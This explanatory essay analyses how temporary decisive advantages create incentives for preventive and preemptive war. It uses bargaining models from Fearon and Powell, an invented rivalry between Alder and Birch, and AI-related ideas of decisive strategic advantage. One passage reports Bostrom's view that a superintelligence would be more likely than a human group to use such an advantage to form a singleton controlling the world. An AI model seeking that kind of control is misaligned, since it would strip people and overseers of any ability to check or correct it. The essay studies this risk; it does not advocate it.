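# Temporary decisive advantages and the incentive to attack first among rival powers

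## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A temporary decisive advantage is a lead, usually in weapons technology, that would let one power defeat its rivals but that those rivals will eventually close. Scholars of international relations have long studied whether such leads cause wars among states that answer to no common authority, and writers on advanced artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question. The central claim is that the power with the lead has a reason to attack before its rivals catch up, and that its rivals have a reason to attack before it gains the lead.

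Suppose two countries, Alder and Birch, both want the same strait. Each has enough missiles on hidden launchers to ruin the other, so neither has attacked. Then Alder builds a sensor that finds every one of Birch's launchers, and could now destroy them all in one night. Birch knows how to blind the sensor but needs two years to do it. During those two years, Alder can win a war that it could not have won before and will not be able to win afterwards. Alder may promise to leave the launchers alone, but no court can hold it to that promise. If Birch had learned of the sensor a year before it was finished, it would have had a good case for bombing the laboratory. Even if nobody attacks, Birch still pays for decoys and extra launchers, and Alder pays to develop the next sensor because Birch may otherwise build one first.

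In general form, the argument runs:

1. Now and then a power gains an offensive lead large enough to defeat its rivals.
2. Such leads fade, because rivals copy the weapon or find a counter to it.
3. The powers want different things, so each would gain something by winning.
4. No authority above the powers can enforce their promises.
5. Therefore a power that holds such a lead has a reason to attack while it can.
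6. Therefore its rivals have a reason to attack earlier, before the lead arrives or before its holder uses it.
7. Therefore all of them arm against both dangers, even if no attack ever comes.

A power with a reason to attack may still hold back, because fear of retaliation outweighs that reason or because a bargain would leave both sides better off than fighting. Some writers go beyond reasons to attack and predict what powers will do. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI might redistribute power among nations, calls it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. This prediction follows from the seven steps only with further assumptions about how strong the reasons to attack are and how often the leads recur.

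The premise about promises has the longest history. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that without an international sovereign, a policy that would bring benefits if everyone cooperated may bring disaster if others do not. Even a government that is content today and sincere in its promises cannot guarantee its successors' restraint, because leaders change and new opportunities arise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, describe a sharper version that they call the power shift problem. The penalties that restrain a state now may look trivial to it once it is far ahead, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it gains that lead and then break its word.

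### Decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) defines a DSA as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that what counts as a DSA depends on circumstances: a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also says that domination may require much more than destruction. Before the sensor existed, for example, Alder and Birch could each ruin the other, but neither had a DSA.

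Patell and Guest use a more demanding definition, which they credit to forthcoming work by Coates. On this definition, a state has a DSA only if it can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest add that the state must reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level. Suppose that Alder and Birch are the only powers in their world. Alder's sensor might then give it a DSA by Bostrom's definition. It would not do so by Coates's unless Alder could also get its way in trade and diplomacy, and could keep doing so after Birch learned to blind the sensor. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could confer a DSA at all, and that separate dispute depends heavily on which definition is used.

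The same paper says that America's adversaries might expect an American DSA to be only temporary, but a temporary DSA is a contradiction in terms if a DSA is by definition something its holder can sustain indefinitely. Separating the lead from the position it can be used to gain resolves the contradiction. Alder's sensor will be worth nothing in two years, and it is decisive only if Alder uses it before then. Alder could use it to disarm Birch and put inspectors in Birch's factories, and the resulting control could last long after the sensor was obsolete.

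Other advantages last by themselves. If Alder's industry grew so much faster than Birch's that Birch could never catch up, an attack next year would be no harder than an attack this year. Alder might still attack out of greed or impatience, but it would have no need to hurry. The argument therefore concerns temporary leads, and it needs a definition between Bostrom's and Coates's. A DSA is a lead, even a temporary one, that is large enough to let its holder defeat or disarm all rivals and gain lasting control.

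In Bostrom's historical examples, as Grace reports them, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its followers. In a guest contribution to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition. He offers this as a reason to doubt that small groups will gain a DSA. It also supports the premise that leads fade, though the wartime exception means that states, the argument's main actors, could still hold a lead for a while.

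Bostrom also distinguishes having a DSA from using it. A project that used its advantage fully would form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world, which no rival could challenge. He thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work) would be more likely to take that step than a human group, partly because human groups are more risk-averse. A reader called Larks, commenting under Grace's post, suggested that in the first years of the atomic bomb the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of its own destruction.

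### Windows, prevention and preemption

Political scientists call a period like Alder's two years a window. It is a window of opportunity for Alder and a window of vulnerability for Birch, which is exposed during it. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, Van Evera hypothesizes that the risk of war rises with the size of the fluctuations in states' relative power. New weapons can open a window, as can a rival's faster economic growth or a change of alliances. A state in relative decline reasons that a war now is better than a war later, so if it thinks a later war is likely, it has a motive to start one now. Windows also do harm less directly, by hurrying negotiations and making the rising side's promises hard to believe.

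Van Evera judges that real windows are rare, though governments often perceive them, and he quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death. If he is right, the first premise is true less often than governments think. That does not make the world much safer, because a government has the same motive to attack whether the window it sees is real or imagined.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is made because the rival seems about to strike. Van Evera cites Germany's war on Russia in 1914 as preventive and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as preemptive. In the invented case, Birch acts preventively if it bombs the laboratory before the sensor works, and preemptively if it launches its missiles during the two years because it believes Alder's strike is hours away. Alder also acts preventively when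 it attacks in the twenty-third month to forestall Birch's recovery, though it may simply want the strait. Van Evera calls that last motive opportunistic, and in a real leader it would be hard to tell apart from the preventive one.

Preemption makes sense only where there is a first-strike advantage, meaning that a side is more likely to win if it attacks than if it is attacked. Van Evera holds that this advantage exists only when the attacker can prepare its strike in secret, the strike shifts the ratio of forces, and offense is strong enough to exploit the shift. The advantage is always two-sided, because if Alder gains by moving first, Birch gains by denying Alder the first move. The economist Thomas Schelling described how this could escalate, with each side fearing that the other's fear will make it strike. Van Evera thinks this almost never happens, perhaps because states seldom see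 themselves as threats and so seldom expect others to be afraid of them. If he is right, the rivals' incentive to attack early comes more from prevention than from mutual panic.

### The security dilemma

Even if Alder built its sensor only to limit the damage from an attack by Birch, the sensor would be just as dangerous to Birch. This problem is called the security dilemma. In Jervis's standard statement, many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was large enough to threaten every state with a coast or colonies.

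Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, if both Britain and Russia built lines, each would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. It therefore recommended that Britain build. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which was the cheapest outcome for both. This reasoning is a small example of the last step of the argument, which does not require anyone to want a war.

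In Jervis's analysis, the main driver of the dilemma is the harm a state suffers if it is exploited, that is, if it cooperates while the other side does not. A state that can survive a surprise can wait to see what its neighbour does. He illustrates this with the American debate over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. A DSA is the extreme case, because the exploited side loses its independence and gets no second chance. Jervis also holds that the dilemma can arise among states that would all prefer to keep the status quo, which suggests that the premise about conflicting goals may be stronger than the argument needs.

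### The offense–defense balance

How large a lead has to be before it is decisive depends on how hard it is to attack, which is usually called the offense–defense balance. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gives two measures of this balance. The first is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The second is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Conquest is almost never easier than defense, so "offense-dominant" means only that conquest is easier than usual.

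Van Evera uses a numerical example to show why the balance affects windows. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states swings from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, the swing changes little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the swing reverses which state can conquer the other.

The same reasoning gives the length of a window. Suppose Alder's lead shrinks steadily from 4:1 to equality over 24 months, so that after *t* months the ratio is *r*(*t*) = 4 − *t*/8. If a successful attack needs a ratio of at least *k*, the window stays open for 8(4 − *k*) months. With *k* = 3, that is 8 months. If conquest is easier, with *k* = 1.5, the same lead gives a window of 20 months.

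Van Evera concludes that easy conquest makes preventive war, preemptive war and arms racing more likely, and that a mistaken belief in easy conquest has the same effects. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that easy conquest should instead make states more careful about starting a war, because losing is more likely to mean total defeat. Van Evera grants that this deduction seems sound but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who reasoned that way.

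A more basic objection is that there may be no single balance to measure. Blagden (2021) reviews the dispute in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*. Critics such as Jack Levy and John Mearsheimer held that the offensive and defensive qualities of new weapons are hard to measure and to tell apart. Keir Lieber challenged the common rule that mobility favours attackers and firepower favours defenders, pointing out that defenders need mobility to reinforce a threatened point and attackers need firepower to break through. Blagden calls it meaningless to assess a technology's offensive or defensive character apart from the geography in which someone will use it. The German army that overran France in 1940, for example, could not do the same across the English Channel. Scholars also disagree on whether to assess the balance at the level of a battle, a campaign or a whole war.

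These objections count against the idea that one number describes how warlike an era will be. The argument about temporary leads requires only that one power, at one moment, has a good enough chance against its actual rivals, or believes it has. Blagden's proposal comes close to this. He takes the motives for war as given by politics and treats the relative ease of attack as one factor in whether a particular state acts on them at a given place and time. Even Lieber, the balance's sharpest critic, offers some support, since he holds that states treat any new technology, including defensive technology, as a possible opening for attack.

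Once the argument is limited to particular cases, however, nobody can infer the danger from a type of weapon. Anyone who claims that a lead is decisive has to show where it would work and against whom. A DSA would have to work against every rival at once, on each one's own ground, which is much harder than finding one neighbour's launchers with a sensor.

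## Why attack when a bargain would cost less?

A power with a temporary lead can gain by attacking, but that alone does not explain why it would attack, because war destroys some of what the two sides could have shared. If both can foresee roughly how a war would turn out, they could agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. For Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why states fight anyway. In his view, most explanations fail because they list a state's reasons for fighting without explaining why it doesn't take a deal instead. One of these is the usual account of preventive war. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so the account must also explain why that state doesn't offer the declining state enough to keep the peace.

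Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps the agreed share. Otherwise they can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Suppose two rival powers, Alder and Birch, dispute a prize worth 1. Alder wins a war with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the war costs Alder *a* and Birch *b*. Alder expects *p* − *a* from fighting and Birch expects 1 − *p* − *b*. If they instead divide the prize peacefully, with *x* for Alder and 1 − *x* for Birch, Alder prefers the division to war when *x* > *p* − *a*. Birch prefers it when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* < *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any division between *p* −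 *a* and *p* + *b*, an interval called the bargaining range, to war. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon measures these costs against the value of winning, so two powers with little to quarrel about have a wide range even if a war between them would do little damage.

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.1. Before Alder builds its sensor, each side has an even chance of winning, and both would accept any division that gives Alder between 0.4 and 0.6 of the strait. With the sensor, Alder's chance rises to 0.9 and the range moves to between 0.8 and 1. Birch now has to give up much more of the strait to avoid war, but there are still divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, so a decisive lead by itself gives Alder a reason to extort concessions rather than to attack.

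This result assumes that the two sides recognize that there is some true probability of victory, do not enjoy gambling with their survival, and can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the last condition usually holds, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that both sides can do better than war even when the prize can't be divided. Alder and Birch could draw lots for the strait, with the same odds that a war would give them, and so face the same gamble without the costs of fighting. But the loser of the draw could refuse to leave. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able and willing to break it. A lead causes rational, well-informed powers to fight only if it creates a commitment problem, which it can do in two ways.

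### Bargains that a first strike would break

For a peace to last, each side must prefer its share to what it could get by launching a surprise attack. Let *f* be Alder's chance of winning if it strikes first, and *s* its chance if Birch does. Alder can always choose to strike first, so it will keep to a division only if *x* is at least *f* − *a*. Birch expects 1 − *s* − *b* from its own first strike, so it will keep to the division only if *x* is at most *s* + *b*. The divisions that can hold now run from *f* − *a* to *s* + *b*. None is left once *f* − *a* exceeds *s* + *b*, or equivalently once

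*f* − *s* > *a* + *b*.

If *f* = 0.7, *s* = 0.3 and war costs each side 0.1, a first strike is worth 0.6 to either Alder or Birch. A peace would have to give each of them at least 0.6 to keep both from attacking, but there is only 1 to share. The first-strike advantage of 0.4 is twice the total cost of the war. Yet if both attacked at once with even odds, each would expect only 0.4, so both would be better off with half each and no war. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than shoot it out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the victim of the first betrayal does not survive to punish it.

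Fearon argues that an offensive advantage creates a commitment problem only if striking first improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking brings smaller losses than defending but no better odds, the advantage only narrows the bargaining range.

Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever deal they made. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome. This is a good argument about weapons that both sides have had for years. It is weaker when one side gains a sudden lead, because years of peace before Alder built its sensor are no evidence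 that peace can survive it.

With a smaller first-strike advantage, some peaceful divisions remain possible, but fear may still undermine them. Suppose that Alder and Birch each have half the strait, that *f* = 0.55 and *s* = 0.45, and that costs are still 0.1. Peace is worth 0.5 to Alder, a successful surprise attack 0.45, a simultaneous clash 0.4, and being surprised 0.35. If Alder is sure that Birch won't attack, it has no reason to attack either. If it thinks there is a chance *z* that Birch is about to strike, holding back is worth 0.5 − 0.15*z* and striking is worth 0.45 − 0.05*z*, so striking is better once *z* passes one half. With a larger advantage, *f* = 0.59 and *s* = 0.41, striking is better once *z* passes one tenth.

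Birch can make the same calculation, so each side's suspicion raises the other's. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Fearon thinks that if each of two governments would hold back knowing the other would, they should be able to settle the matter by talking. He notes that Powell argued in 1989 that no spiral of mutual fear exists between rational adversaries. That reply works best when each side knows the other's odds. If Birch cannot tell whether Alder's first-strike chance is 0.55 or 0.7, an assurance from Alder means little, because Alder would offer the same assurance if it were planning to attack. But then hidden information explains much of why they might fight.

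### Bargains that a shift in power would break

Alder's lead will end, which creates a commitment problem even if nobody gains from surprise. Suppose the strait yields revenue of 1 each year, and a unit of revenue next year is worth *d* units now, where *d*, the discount factor, is below 1. Revenue from this year onwards is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *d*). The winner of a war takes all the revenue from then on, and each side pays its cost of fighting once. Alder wins with probability *p* if they fight this year, but only *q* if they fight later.

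Attacking now gives Alder

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *a*.

Alder compares this with the best peace that Birch can offer. This year, Birch can hand over all the revenue, which is worth 1. From next year, Birch could go to war and expect (1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*) − *b*, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than that. Subtracting this amount from the total of 1/(1 − *d*) leaves *q*/(1 − *d*) + *b* for Alder. Alder has to wait a year for it, so the best peace is worth

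1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) + *b*].

Alder attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives the condition

*d*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*) > (1 − *d*)(*a* + *d*·*b*).

The left side grows as Birch's future chance of winning, 1 − *q*, rises above its present chance, 1 − *p*. The right side grows with the costs of war. This is a case of Powell's general condition, with the costs of war treated as lump sums, as Fearon does.

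Let *d* = 0.9, so that the whole stream is worth 10, and let each side's cost of fighting be 1. Alder's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to Alder. The best peace it can get is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 + 1) = 6.4, so Alder attacks.

Birch would pay more than 6.4 to prevent this. A war now is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to Birch, so a deal that gave Alder 9 and Birch 1 would leave both better off than fighting. But Birch cannot make that deal believable, because it has only one year's revenue to give while it is weak. The rest would have to come later, when Birch will be strong enough to refuse. In Powell's account, no promise can prevent war when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than the war would cost both sides together. Birch's amount rises from 0 this year to 4 next year, a gain worth 3.6 today, while the war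 would cost the two sides only 2.

Small changes to the numbers make peace possible again. If Alder's present chance of winning is only 0.6, attack is worth 5, well below the 6.4 from the best peace. If its chance is 0.9 but war costs each side 2, attack is worth 7 and the best peace 7.3. Alder is indifferent between the two when war costs each side about 1.84, or 18% of the value of the whole stream.

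| Case | Chance of winning, now and next year | Cost to each side | Value of attacking | Best peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader about to lose its lead | 0.9, then 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Leader with a slight lead | 0.6, then 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Leader facing a costlier war | 0.9, then 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Laggard about to fall behind | 0.5, then 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |

In the middle two rows, peace is possible but not guaranteed. The calculation assumes that Birch, once strong, gives Alder as much as Alder could possibly hope for. In Fearon's own model, the rising state instead makes all the demands and leaves the declining state just enough to prefer peace to war. Alder would then get only 4 from next year on, and the best peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so it would attack even with a chance of 0.6. Higher costs of war would not help either, because a strong Birch could use Alder's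 greater reluctance to fight to extract more from it. The condition therefore identifies the cases in which no bargain can hold. In a wide range of cases below it, whether there is war depends on how much the rising side demands.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage fits the same pattern. If Alder holds back today, Birch may strike first, which would lower Alder's chance of winning from *f* to *s*. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. Preventive and preemptive wars thus share a cause, although a preemptive attacker is trying to avoid a shift that may come within hours.

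The table's last row shows Birch's position in the year before the sensor works. Birch has an even chance of winning now, but that chance is about to drop to 0.1. If the drop were permanent, attacking would be worth 4 to Birch and the best peace 2.8, so Birch would bomb the laboratory. The same condition therefore applies to both a leader whose advantage is about to end and a rival whose position is about to get worse.

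Fearon stresses that the declining state in his model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. In his example, the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but an Iraq in control of the Gulf's oil could have driven up the price. Birch, by contrast, fears an attack, because Alder's lead will be brief. If the lead were permanent, Alder could live on tribute and would have no reason to hurry. Since it will last only a year in this example, Alder will attack while it can, and Birch can expect nothing from that war (0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0). Even if Alder gave Birch all of this year's revenue, waiting would be worth only 1 to Birch, compared with 4 for attacking first. By these numbers, a rival has more reason to strike early against a lead that will soon end than against one that will last.

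A longer window would postpone Alder's attack without preventing it. If Alder's chance will stay at 0.9 for another year, it loses only time by waiting, and Birch can compensate it for the delay. A payment of 0.8 is enough, since 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8. Birch pays because it keeps 0.2 that it would otherwise have lost. If both sides know which year is the window's last, Alder attacks in that year. If Birch might blind the sensor ahead of schedule, Alder has a reason to attack sooner.

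### Can concessions keep up with a decline?

Some theories of great wars hold that a rising state builds up grievances against an order designed by others, and fights when it is strong enough to change that order. Kim and Morrow (1992) object in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that a state should press for changes whenever it expects to gain by doing so. If everyone can see the shift in power coming, other states will make concessions as it happens, and grievances will not accumulate. They add that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, great wars begin as small ones and grow when other powers intervene, as the war between Austria and Serbia did in 1914.

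In Kim and Morrow's model, a shift in power can still lead to war because the two sides evaluate the changing risks of fighting differently. War also becomes more likely as its expected costs fall. A decisive lead can lower those expected costs, since a power that expects to disarm its rival in one night does not expect a long and bloody war.

The objection also holds only if the concessions can be large enough. In the example, Birch is willing to concede everything it has this year, but that is not enough, and the shift is over before it can concede more. If the shift took longer, Birch could hand over several years' revenue while it was weak. However, the political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, although Powell summarizes the condition in terms of large, rapid shifts.

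With the same numbers, suppose that Alder's chance falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in equal steps over *n* years, and that Birch gives Alder all the revenue until the decline is complete. Birch can then secure a future worth 4, which is worth 4 × 0.9ⁿ today, so Alder can get at most 10 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ from peace. This is 6.4 for a one-year decline, as before, 6.76 for a two-year decline, and about 7.38 for a four-year decline. An attack at the start is still worth 8, so Alder prefers peace only if the decline takes seven years or more.

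The condition for peace has to count the whole expected decline in Alder's chance and the time Birch has to compensate Alder for it. In the four-year case, the chance falls by just 0.1 a year. If the condition counted only the first year's fall, it would easily permit peace, with the best bargain worth 9.1 and attack worth 8. But that calculation assumes that next year Birch could commit itself to a settlement based on Alder's chance of 0.8. Birch could not keep that promise, because both know that the chance will go on falling to 0.5.

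Kim and Morrow are therefore right about declines that are slow enough. How slow they must be depends on the costs of war and on how much the powers care about the future. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare, which suggests that ordinary growth usually leaves time for concessions. A lead that depends on one device can end much more abruptly, on the day the rival copies or blinds the device.

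### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the model, victory is final, but real losers often recover. Suppose that whoever loses the war recovers after some years, and that Alder then gets 0.6 of the revenue each year, the most it could have had by keeping the peace. If recovery takes five years, attacking is worth about 6.23, less than the 6.4 from peace. If it takes six, attacking is worth 6.41, slightly more than peace. To gain from attacking, Alder must therefore succeed on the first night and then keep Birch weak for a good part of the period it cares about.

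However, peace is not always safer when victory is not final. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2019) models two periods in which the loser of a war survives, but a victory increases both the winner's military strength and its political power (its share of resources in peacetime). In the simplest version, a side with a military share of 0.9 and a political share of 0.5 attacks whenever its losses from fighting would be less than 0.4. If both shares are 0.9, it gains nothing by fighting. The main cause of war is thus the mismatch between military and political power. Looking ahead usually makes the players more aggressive, because winning now improves their later position. The simplest version leaves out bargaining, so it does not directly resolve Fearon's puzzle, but it does show why a power might start a war that it knows will not be the last.

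The result also depends on how the model treats the costs of war. With lump-sum costs, the right side of the condition shrinks towards zero as *d* approaches 1, so very patient states would fight over almost any decline, because a single payment is trivial compared with an endless stream of revenue. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the whole stream. Patient states then fight over a sudden decline if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction that survives the war, exceeds the fraction destroyed. If the chance of winning falls by 0.4, they fight when war would destroy a tenth of everything, since 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is more than 0.1. They don't fight when it would destroy three tenths, since 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is less than 0.3. A war with a high risk of nuclear retaliation would destroy far more than three tenths of what most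 governments value, which partly explains why a government might not use even a very large lead.

So far both sides have known the odds. If they disagree about them, the bargaining range may vanish even without a shift in power. In Fearon's $100 game, two players who are each certain of winning will each demand at least $80. Rational players could in principle share what they know, but they have reasons to conceal and exaggerate. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Announcing this would not have proved it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, to get Birch to pay 0.8 of the revenue, Alder has to convince Birch that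 the sensor works, but a convincing demonstration may teach Birch how to blind it. A secret lead is therefore harder to bargain over than the lead in the model.

But better information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Uncertainty also makes it hard to predict which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a direct response to Fearon's article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the worked example, Alder attacks if each side's cost is 1 but can be bought off if it is 2, and no government can estimate the cost of an unprecedented war that closely.

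The other large assumption is that Birch cannot give Alder anything in advance. Alder's shortfall is 8 − 6.4 = 1.6. If Birch could hand over assets worth 1.6 today, and could not take them back later, Alder would have no reason to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may even gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, since that can save it from attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains. Birch might likewise leave the sensor partly unblinded, or accept some arrangement that makes its promises credible.

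Transfers can also make matters worse, because what one side gives up may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Yet such concessions need not lead to war. Fearon proved, as Powell reports, that if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can keep demanding a little more and the weaker side will keep giving way. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in the odds, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, the jump has to be fairly large. If war destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

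All these calculations treat a country as having a single set of interests. Powell shows what happens when a ruling faction also has to think about staying in office. Suppose that a war would destroy a tenth of the prize and that the country would win with a chance of 0.9. The country as a whole should accept any share above 0.81. But suppose the faction in power gets 80% of whatever the country has, its domestic opponents get the rest, and the government's chance of staying in office is 0.5 after a peaceful settlement and 0.9 after a victory. By Powell's formula, the ruling faction would then reject even a settlement that gave its country the entire prize. Its domestic opponents could prevent the war if the government believed their promise to share the proceeds more generously once in power, but it has no more reason to believe them than Alder has to believe Birch.

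## If leads shift at random, is an attack bound to come?

The power-shift condition shows when a power would attack, given a lead that is about to end, but not how often anyone holds such a lead. Some writers think that because technology advances unpredictably, if rivals coexist for long enough, one of them will eventually be able to defeat the rest, and sooner or later a power in that position will do so. The first step in this argument depends on how leads grow and shrink, and the second on how the powers that hold them act.

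### Why leads open and close

Discoveries can't be scheduled, so two laboratories with equal budgets may solve the same problem years apart. Once one succeeds, the other knows that a solution exists, and can spy on its rival or take apart a captured example. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. The lagging side can also look for a countermeasure, which may cost much less than the weapon did.

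A lead also makes countermeasures more valuable. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a forum essay, compares fears of a badly upset balance to the predictions, popular in the early 2000s, that declining oil supplies would bring down civilization. Expensive oil made new drilling and substitutes profitable, and a weapon that threatens everyone similarly makes everyone willing to spend more on stopping it. This is a good reason to expect leads to fade, but it is less reassuring about the time before they do, because Alder needs only one night to use its lead.

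A window for attack can also open when neither side has pulled ahead. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In its model of a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly along the front. The attacker concentrates its force at a few points, though only a limited number of troops can usefully fit at each.

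In one case that Garfinkel and Dafoe plot, the front has ten points, at most one unit of force fits at each, and a breakthrough requires twice the defender's local strength. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, where the defender has 0.1 units. The attacker loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, it attacks at two points and gets 1.2 through. With four units each, only 0.8 gets through. With five each, nothing does, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't send more than one unit against it.

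Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. If a system has *N* flaws, and attacker and defender independently find *A* and *D* of them, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that the defender missed. With ten flaws in total, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 again if each finds nine. Investment at first helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defense, and later helps the defender close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that it may have mattered in 1940, when Germany went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both sides had spent twice as much, the result might have been notably better for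 the defense.

The saturation point exists only if the number of places to defend is limited. In the software model, no new flaws appear during the contest, but real developers keep adding them. However, if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula implies. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the conditions for this pattern, so more spending will not eventually make every kind of attack harder.

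Where the pattern holds, the early years of a new kind of weapon are the dangerous ones, even between equal rivals. During those years, each side may be able to attack the other successfully, which creates a first-strike problem. Further investment could end this dangerous period without any new discovery.

It is hard to tell how much the balance has moved in practice. Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* relies partly on a graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no obvious long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that this hints at some form of stability but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The objection is especially strong for decisive leads. If Alder's sensor let it disarm Birch without a fight, the graph would not show that the balance had changed completely.

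### How long before someone has a decisive lead?

A simple model shows what randomness alone implies. Let *G* be the size of Alder's lead, which starts at 0 and is negative when Birch is ahead. *G* follows a random walk, in which many small, independent advances push it up and down. Its change over a year averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Either power has a DSA when it leads by 3. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a real rivalry in such units.

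After *t* years, *G* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √*t*. At ten years that is 3.16, so Alder has a 17.1% chance of leading by more than 3. But Alder might have reached 3 earlier and then slipped back. For every path that reaches 3 and ends above it, an equally likely mirror-image path reaches 3 and ends below it. The chance that Alder has reached 3 at some point is therefore twice 17.1%, or about 34.3%, and Birch's chance is the same. Adding the two gives 68.6%, but this double-counts the 0.9% of cases in which both have held such a lead, so the chance that at least one has is about 68%.

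The same reasoning gives the chance for any number of years as

*P*(*t*) = 4 × [*Q*(3/√*t*) − *Q*(9/√*t*) + *Q*(15/√*t*) − …],

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. After 50 years the chance is over 99%. The average wait is only 9 years, because the square of the gap grows by 1 a year on average and equals 9 when one side first reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 6 instead of 3, the average wait would be 36 years.

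On these assumptions, a decisive lead is almost certain within a lifetime. But the random walk leaves out copying and countermeasures. Suppose that the same advances keep arriving, while half of any gap closes each year. *G* then stays close to zero, with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.85, and a lead of 3 becomes an extreme event. The average wait is now

*W* = 2 ∫₀³ e^(*κy*²) [∫₀^*y* e^(−*κz*²) d*z*] d*y*,

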